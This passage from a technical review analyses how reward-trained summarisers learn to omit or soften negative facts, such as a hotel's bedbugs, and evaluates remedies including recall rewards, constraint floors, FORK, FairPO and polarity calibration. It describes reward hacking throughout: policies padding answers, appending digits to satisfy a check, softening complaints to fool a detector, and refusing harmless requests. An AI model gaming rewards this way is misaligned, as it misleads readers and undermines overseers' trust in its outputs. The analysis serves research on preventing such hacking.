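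The three-fact hotel example shows how this can penalize omission. A summary that mentions the location, the staff and the bedbugs gets 10 points. Leaving out the bedbugs lowers recall to 2/3 and the reward to 8, and this 2-point loss exactly cancels the gain in sentiment. When the two rewards are added together with β = 1, the policy mentions the bedbugs in 80% of its summaries and omits them in 19%, as the reference model did.

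The protection almost disappears when the source lists many facts. If the source has 20 facts and the summary includes 19, the accuracy reward falls only from 10 to about 9.74, so omitting the bedbugs still gains 1.74 points overall. If the other 19 facts appear in every summary, the trained policy mentions the bedbugs 40% of the time, omits them 54% of the time and denies them 6% of the time. These shares are close to those under the sentiment reward alone.

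### Rebuilding the source from the summary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, developed a reward for completeness that needs no list of facts. Their summariser condenses the histories of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks such as searching the web or fixing software. Training works as follows:

1. The summariser reads the older part of an agent's history and writes a summary.
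2. A program splits that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A second model, which doesn't change during training, tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that remains visible.
4. An LLM judge compares each rebuilt block with the original and scores its precision and recall.

The reward is the average of precision plus recall over the hidden blocks, minus a length penalty of λ · |S|/L, where |S| is the summary's length and L is the maximum length. Without this penalty, the summariser could score well by copying most of the history. With λ = 0.1, a summary of maximum length loses 0.1 points, while perfect reconstruction scores 2. A sentence that takes up 2% of the maximum length therefore raises the reward if it improves the reconstruction score by more than 0.002. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of λ, and 0.1 worked best.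 Larger values made the summariser discard useful information.

An agent using these summaries fixed 59% of the software problems in one benchmark, compared with 63% when it kept its full history and 56% when it wrote its own summaries. Zhang and colleagues also trained a summariser using an LLM judge's direct ratings of its summaries as the reward. On a separate memory test, that summariser scored 0.36, compared with 0.47 for the reconstruction-trained version and 0.43 for the same model without training. This fits the earlier evidence that judges are poor at noticing missing information when they have nothing specific to look for.

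In principle, the same method would work on hotel reviews. If the only review that mentions bedbugs is hidden, the second model could hardly rebuild it from a favourable summary that leaves them out. But the reward depends on how much text the summary helps to recover, so a long description of breakfast could count for more than one line about bedbugs. The method may also give too little reward for including common complaints. If a dozen reviews in different blocks mention bedbugs, some will almost certainly remain visible, and the second model could guess the complaint without the summary. Zhang and colleagues tested only agent histories and did not compare favourable and unfavourable content.

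### When coverage pays for padding

Rewards that count only what an answer includes encourage padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with the standard rubric reward, which is the weighted share of listed points that an answer covers. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the average answer became nearly four times as long, and the share of statements that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

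The rubrics are part of the cause. In the collection that Ryu and colleagues used, about 90% of the items require something to be present and only about 9% require something to be absent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, during training. They concluded that more accurate checking isn't enough if the rubric has no penalties for important faults.

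Ryu and colleagues' remedy, FORK, adds precision to the reward. An LLM splits each answer into units of about one sentence, and a unit counts towards precision only if it is correct and necessary. To decide what is necessary, FORK gives each point in the rubric one credit and divides it equally among the units that address that point. Two sentences that repeat the same warning would get half a credit each. A unit is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the LLM.

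FORK then combines precision P with coverage R:

(1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R)

Here β sets the relative importance of coverage and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With β = 1, the formula is the F1 score. The results on the medical questions were:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
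| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Setting β to 1.25 raised coverage to 35.8%, matching the coverage-only reward, while precision remained fairly high at 49.0%. When Ryu and colleagues instead used a simple average of precision and coverage, precision reached 55.3% but coverage was only 26.2%. A simple average lets a policy make up for missing content with higher precision, which is harder under a harmonic mean.

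FORK depends even more than a plain coverage reward on having a complete rubric, because it penalizes content missing from the rubric instead of just not rewarding it. Suppose the hotel rubric lists the location and the staff but not the bedbugs. Under a plain coverage reward, a summary that covers both listed points scores 1 whether or not it mentions the bedbugs. Under FORK with β = 1, the sentence about bedbugs counts as unnecessary because it addresses no listed point, so precision falls to 2/3 and the reward to 0.8.

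### What a missing fact should cost

A factuality reward discourages omission only if someone lists the facts in the source before the policy writes its summary and the reward falls when a listed fact is missing. The reward also needs a penalty for false claims and some limit on irrelevant or repeated text. Without these, a policy can cover more of the listed facts by guessing or by copying the reviews.

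The size of the penalty for omitting a fact matters as much as the design of the reward. With the sentiment reward used here, the penalty for leaving out the bedbugs must be at least 2 points to cancel the gain. A recall term that treats all facts equally can't guarantee a penalty that large when the list of facts is long. Weighting the facts by importance helps, but the weights may have to be very unequal. With the F1 reward from the clinical study, the bedbugs would need a third of the total weight, however many other facts there were.

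Even a large reward for overall recall doesn't protect negative facts if the policy can replace them with positive ones. Imagine reviews that contain 16 positive facts and 4 negative ones, all with the same weight:

| | Reference model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive facts kept | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Negative facts kept | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Overall recall | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |

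Both sets of summaries get the same F1, so any sentiment reward gives the trained policy the higher total. Making the recall term ten times larger would not change the ranking, because recall is also the same for both. To change it, the reward would have to distinguish the lost complaints from the added compliments, either by giving serious complaints more weight or by directly scoring the balance of positive and negative content.

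## Can constraints or balance rewards keep negative content in?

A developer can require the policy to keep a minimum share of the negative facts while training it to raise its sentiment score. In theory this can cancel the whole gain from omission, but the published experiments on constrained training limit other things, such as harmful text. Researchers have tested rewards for balance on product reviews, where the trained summarisers restored some complaints but left out others.

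### A floor on negative recall

With a floor, the developer no longer has to decide how many points a missing fact should cost. The training problem is to maximise

average sentiment reward − β · KL divergence, subject to R⁻ ≥ c

where R⁻ is the recall of negative facts and c is the floor. The usual way to solve it is to add a bonus of λ points for recall and adjust λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(c − R⁻))

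Here α is a step size and λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. While recall is below the floor, λ rises, which increases the reward for a mention. When recall is above the floor, λ falls, but never below zero.

In the two-option hotel case with β = 1, 80% of the reference model's summaries mention the bedbugs, and omitting them raises the reward by 2 points. A bonus of λ for mentioning them reduces that gain to 2 − λ, so the odds of omission become 0.25 · exp(2 − λ). Keeping mentions at 80% requires λ = 2, which cancels the gain from omission. A floor of 70% requires a λ of about 1.46.

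| Floor on mentions | λ needed |
| --- | --- |
| None (mentions fall to 35%) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.61 |
| 70% | 1.46 |
| 80% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.81 |
| 99% | 5.21 |

The developer doesn't need to work out these values. Suppose the floor is 80%, α is 2, and the policy reaches its optimum each time λ changes. λ then climbs from 0 to 0.90, 1.36 and 1.60, while mentions rise from 35% to 57%, 68% and 73%. In a real run the policy lags behind λ, so λ can overshoot and come back down. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this in a model trained to limit harmful answers, where λ rose while harmfulness was over the limit and fell once it was under.

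A fixed bonus of 2 points would work equally well here, but only because the gain from omission happens to be 2. If the classifier gave 4 points for leaving out the bedbugs, mentions would fall to 35% under the same bonus, whereas λ would rise to 4 automatically. The recall rewards in the previous section are fixed bonuses of this kind.

Strengthening the KL penalty is a blunter remedy because it restrains every change alike. Suppose that a livelier opening sentence also earns 2 points, appears in 20% of the reference model's summaries, and has nothing to do with whether they mention the bedbugs. The three approaches then compare as follows:

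| Training | Mentions the bedbugs | Has a livelier opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1, no floor | 35% | 65% |
| β = 3.7, no floor | 70% | 30% |
| β = 1, floor of 70% | 70% | 65% |

The stronger penalty preserves mentions of the bedbugs by giving up most of the improvement in style, and no finite β can keep those mentions at 80%. Sentiment-aware KL regularisation is more selective, but it targets emotional words without checking which facts they convey.

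A floor can also protect warnings that hindsight ratings would miss, such as the one about the blocked fire exit.

A single floor on recall constrains only the average across complaints. Suppose some hotels have a slow lift and an equal number have bedbugs. Omitting the lift gains 1 point, and omitting the bedbugs gains 3. The reference model mentions each problem 80% of the time. With a floor of 80% on the average, λ settles at about 2.3, and the policy mentions the lift in 94% of the relevant summaries but the bedbugs in only 66%. The most serious complaints probably lower the sentiment score most, so a single floor protects them least. Separate floors for minor and serious complaints, each with its own λ, would keep both at 80%.

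### What researchers have constrained so far

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combine several component models, each of which is a good guide to quality only up to some score. Their method uses constraints to keep each component within its useful range, with Lagrange multipliers as changing weights. They also found that correlation between the components affects where those limits lie, so a limit measured for one component alone may be wrong for the combination.

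*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers train policies without a KL penalty and compare their scores with those of a better "gold" model to find a score limit. They then train a policy to reach that limit while staying as close as possible to the reference model. For the hotel summaries, this would cap the sentiment score and so limit omission somewhat. But the cap doesn't distinguish between a policy that could reach it by dropping the bedbugs and one that could reach it by writing livelier openings.

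*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model on people's judgments of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on their judgments of which is more harmful. The policy maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, the weight on cost, using a moving average of recent costs to check whether the policy is over the threshold.

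Later work has mostly changed how strict the threshold is or how training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several variants, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO, which solves the problem by supervised learning. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still uses the original set-up, a helpfulness reward with a limit on expected harm. None of these methods constrains the recall of negative facts.

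These results on harm limits are little help in predicting whether a recall floor would work, because a policy can meet any limit on harmful text by writing less, or nothing, while a recall floor requires it to include content. The mathematical formulation in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does allow for floors. Its thresholds set minimum performance requirements, and negative recall could be one of them.

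### A limit on hacking features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, applied a constraint directly to reward hacking. Their method repairs a policy after reward training, without access to the original reward model:

1. A network learns to tell the trained policy's answers from the reference model's. Its score serves as a reconstruction of the reward that caused the difference.
2. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score.
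3. The researchers collect examples of hacked answers and mark the features that raise the score unusually far on them.
4. They train the policy on the remaining, "clean" part of the reward, while keeping the part from the marked features below a ceiling.

A multiplier enforces the ceiling, which is typically 10% to 20% of the marked features' original contribution. Beigi and colleagues compared this ceiling with a fixed penalty on the same features and with several standard remedies in three situations: one where the "true" score was known, one where the reward favoured long answers, and one where the reward made the policy refuse harmless requests.

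| Method | Proxy score minus true score | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the proxy reward | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Fixed penalty on marked features | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Ceiling on marked features | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |

The ceiling and the fixed penalty performed about equally well, and both did much better than the KL penalty. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which features to suppress. The multiplier's advantage is that nobody has to tune the size of the penalty by hand.

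Of these faults, refusing harmless requests is the most similar to omission, though it is easier to notice. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. Collecting examples of omission would mean comparing summaries with their sources.

The method could also miss omission entirely because of how it selects features. It marks a feature only if the feature adds to the score on hacked examples. If the reward subtracts points for complaints, the responsible feature is active when a summary mentions the bedbugs and inactive when it doesn't. The feature contributes nothing to the score of a summary that omits the bedbugs, so the method doesn't mark it. The method might still find a feature that adds points for unbroken praise, if the reconstructed reward has one.

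### Setting how often a fact appears

Another approach starts from the frequency that the developer wants. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution of texts that has the required frequency and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. It has the form

p(y) ∝ a(y) · exp(λ · φ(y))

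where a is the original model and φ(y) is 1 if text y has the property and 0 if it doesn't. To find λ, they draw a large sample from the original model and adjust λ until the reweighted sample has the right frequency. They then train a policy to match the reweighted distribution.

In the hotel example, a developer could start from the sentiment-trained policy, which mentions the bedbugs 35% of the time, and train it to mention them 80% of the time. This again requires a λ of 2, because the optimal distribution is the same as for sentiment training with a floor of 80%.

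Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. With a target of 50%, the share rose to about 36%. In another run they set targets for four professions at once:

| Profession | Before | Target | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

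The policy came close to the targets for the professions that had to become rarer or stay as common as before, but reached only half the target for science. The formula gives the ideal distribution, but training a network to match it is hard. A policy that has almost stopped mentioning complaints might likewise start mentioning only some of them again.

The same paper compares its distributional method with a KL-penalized reward, as used by Ziegler and colleagues, for training GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". In a sample of 10,000 texts from the policy trained with the penalty, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times, and another sentence appeared 3,560 times. The published samples from the distributional method appeared once each.

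A developer may want every summary to include a certain fact, such as the bedbugs. The ideal policy then has the same distribution as the reference model's summaries that mention them. Since the reference model mentions the bedbugs 80% of the time, this policy's KL divergence from it is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats, compared with 1.6 nats for a policy that never mentions them. The developer could also skip the training, draw several summaries from the reference model and keep one that mentions the bedbugs.

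### Meeting the requirement in the wrong way

Each of these methods needs a program that decides whether a summary contains the fact, and the policy will learn whatever satisfies that program. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from translation. The paper extends the distributional method to tasks with a source text, and one test required the policy to write number words such as "two" as digits. The original model's translations met the requirement 0.6% of the time. A policy trained only to maximise the requirement learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation, which satisfied the check but ruined the text. The distributional method met the requirement about 70% of the time with almost no loss of quality, because its target stays close to the original model.

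Korbak and colleagues also required summaries of news articles to contain at least four named people, places or organisations, all of which had to occur in the article. Training increased the number of correct and relevant names, but any four names from the article met the requirement, so the policy could still leave out an important one.

A hotel summariser has an easier way to cheat than appending digits, since it can soften the complaint. Suppose the reference model reports the bedbugs directly in 75% of its summaries, mentions "small housekeeping concerns" in 5%, and omits the problem in 20%. The sentiment rewards are 0, 1.5 and 2, and the detector counts the vague phrase as a mention. With a floor of 80%, the optimal policies are:

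| | Reported directly | Softened | Omitted | Mentions counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 75% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 80% |
| β = 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 20% | 80% |

The constraint holds exactly in every row, but at β = 0.5 only a third of readers learn about the bedbugs. λ doesn't help because it adds the same bonus whether or not the mention is direct. A detector that counts only direct statements would fix this.

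Detectors also make mistakes. If this one wrongly found a mention in 30% of the summaries that omit the bedbugs, a measured rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of about 71%. As with the automatic judges, the error would probably grow during training. A detector that misses real mentions can make the floor unreachable, in which case λ keeps rising until recall outweighs everything else in the reward.

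### Matching the tone of the reviews

Balance rewards compare the positive and negative content of a summary with that of its source. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, discussed in the section on measurement, trains a policy on this comparison. The researchers had found that existing summarisers exaggerate the majority view, so when most reviews are favourable, the summaries tend to be even more favourable.

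A sentiment classifier gives each sentence a probability of being positive, and the average over a text's sentences is its polarity. The reward adds up three terms:

- the difference between the summary's polarity and the reviews', counted negatively, with a weight of 1
- how similar the summary's content is to the reviews', with a weight of 0.5
- how likely a classifier thinks it is that the summary is grammatical, with a weight of 0.2

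The policy was Flan-T5-large, a small model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries of Amazon products. Those summaries came from professional review sites and included sections on each product's strengths and weaknesses. The tests covered 200 products, with up to 100 reviews each:

| Summaries | Average difference in polarity | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 0.141 | – |
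| Imitation only | 0.178 | 29.2 |
| Polarity reward only | 0.125 | 25.2 |
| All three rewards | 0.153 | 28.4 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. With all three rewards, the polarity difference fell by 14% and the change in ROUGE was not statistically significant. With the polarity reward alone, the summaries matched the tone of the reviews better than the human-written ones did, but lost some content.

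The method also reduced the difference on political news, from 0.161 to 0.139. In this case, the classifier estimated how conservative a text was, and each source consisted of three articles about the same event.

Four annotators then compared the product summaries with the reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average bias in polarity was 0.45 after imitation and 0.35 after calibration. The paper doesn't give the number of summaries, but every published score is consistent with as few as 20 judgments per system. If there were that few, the improvement is very uncertain.

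In one published example, calibration restored an omitted complaint. The reviews of a hiking boot had a polarity of 0.72. The imitation-only model's summary contained only praise and had a polarity of 0.98. After calibration, the summary ended with "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use" and its polarity was 0.77. But ChatGPT's summary of the same reviews also reported slippery laces, worn treads and a rubber part that came unglued after three weeks. The calibrated summary left these out and mentioned good arch support twice. ChatGPT's summary had a polarity of 0.56, so the reward would have penalized it for being too negative.

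The polarity reward can even favour omitting a rare but serious complaint, such as bedbugs in a hotel. Suppose 95% of the sentences in the hotel's reviews are positive, each sentence scores 1 if positive and 0 if negative, and the summary has four sentences. Without the bedbugs, the summary's polarity is 1, which is 0.05 from the reviews' 0.95. With one sentence about them, its polarity is 0.75, which is 0.20 away. Leaving them out therefore raises the reward by 0.15. Omission gives a four-sentence summary a higher reward whenever more than 87.5% of the review sentences are positive, as they may well be at a popular hotel with a recent infestation.

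The experiment corrected a bias that the model had learned by imitation, and no sentiment reward opposed the correction. In the boot example, mentioning the blisters improved the polarity term by about 0.21 points. That term would need a weight of more than 9 to cancel a 2-point gain in sentiment, and the content term would then count for little.

### Giving positive and negative reviews equal coverage

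FairPO, which Li and colleagues developed in 2025, compares how well a summary represents reviews with different ratings. An entailment model estimates the probability that a review supports each sentence of the summary, and the review's coverage is the average of these probabilities. Their Equal Coverage measure calculates how far the average coverage of each group of reviews (positive, neutral and negative) is from the average for all reviews. It is 0 if all three groups have the same coverage. Coverage Parity does the same over a collection of products, so a summary that favours praise can cancel one that favours complaints.

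To train a model, Li and colleagues build pairs of better and worse summaries:

1. The model summarises all the reviews of a product, and the program identifies the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented group.
2. The program removes a random 10% of the reviews, taken from the overrepresented group, and the model writes a second summary.
3. It writes a third after the program has instead removed reviews from the underrepresented group.
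4. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage becomes the preferred text and the one with the worst becomes the rejected text.

Removing reviews makes the summaries in a pair differ more in balance than random variation would. Training then uses a modified form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs that correct an imbalance across the whole collection. For example, if negative reviews have been underrepresented lately, a pair gets more weight when its preferred summary covers them well.

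On Amazon reviews, with eight reviews per product and summaries of about 50 words, both measures improved (lower is better):

| Model | Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.95 → 6.87 | 1.89 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.36 → 6.32 | 2.83 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.32 → 6.18 | 2.48 → 0.44 |

Imbalance across the collection fell by about 80%, but imbalance within individual summaries fell by only 14% to 26%. Someone choosing a hotel reads the summary for that hotel, so the smaller improvement is the relevant one. Neither measure shows the direction of an imbalance, so the scores could improve because the summaries kept more complaints or because they kept more praise.

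An LLM judge rated Li and colleagues' more balanced summaries about as highly as the original models' summaries for fluency, relevance and factuality. Asking the models for fair summaries in the prompt was less reliable, and with Gemma 2 it lowered quality sharply. The team also tried the policy-gradient method from the polarity calibration paper. It barely changed Llama's scores, and training was too unstable to use on the other two models. This wasn't a full replication because the original method also learns from human-written summaries, which their data didn't include.

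In the human evaluation, three annotators compared each of 30 pairs of summaries, one from a model trained with FairPO and one from the same model trained with ordinary DPO. They were given the reviews and a list of the distinct positive and negative opinions that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from them. The annotators worked out what share of the positive opinions and what share of the negative opinions each summary mentioned, then chose the summary whose two shares were closer. FairPO won 18 pairs and DPO won 9.

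The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but a simple two-sided sign test on the 27 decided pairs gives a p-value of about 0.12. Agreement between the annotators was moderate (Randolph's kappa = 0.40). The annotators were in effect told to calculate the polarity gap by hand, so the study must have produced recall figures for positive and negative opinions. The paper doesn't include these figures, which would have shown whether FairPO restored omitted complaints.

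The coverage measure used in training is further from counting facts than the human evaluation is. It measures how much of the summary each review supports, not how much of each review the summary includes. If all eight guests praise the location and two also report bedbugs, "Guests love the central location" gets a perfect score of 0 because every review supports it, even though it omits the bedbugs. A very general sentence such as "Guests stayed at the hotel" would score equally well, although the relevance check would probably catch it.

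FairPO also has trouble with rare complaints. To avoid removing a whole group, it works only with groups that make up more than 10% of a product's reviews. If 15 of a hotel's 200 reviews (7.5%) were negative, it would never build a pair by removing some of the negative ones.

The published samples show mixed results. For a bed topper, Gemma 2's output mentioned some customers' back pain when the model was trained with FairPO, but not when it was trained with DPO. For what appears to be a pair of tweezers, Llama's DPO output mentioned that some customers found them painful to use. Its FairPO output mentioned flimsiness and a high price but left out the pain. FairPO doesn't measure how serious a complaint is, so its training signal doesn't favor mentioning the pain over the price.
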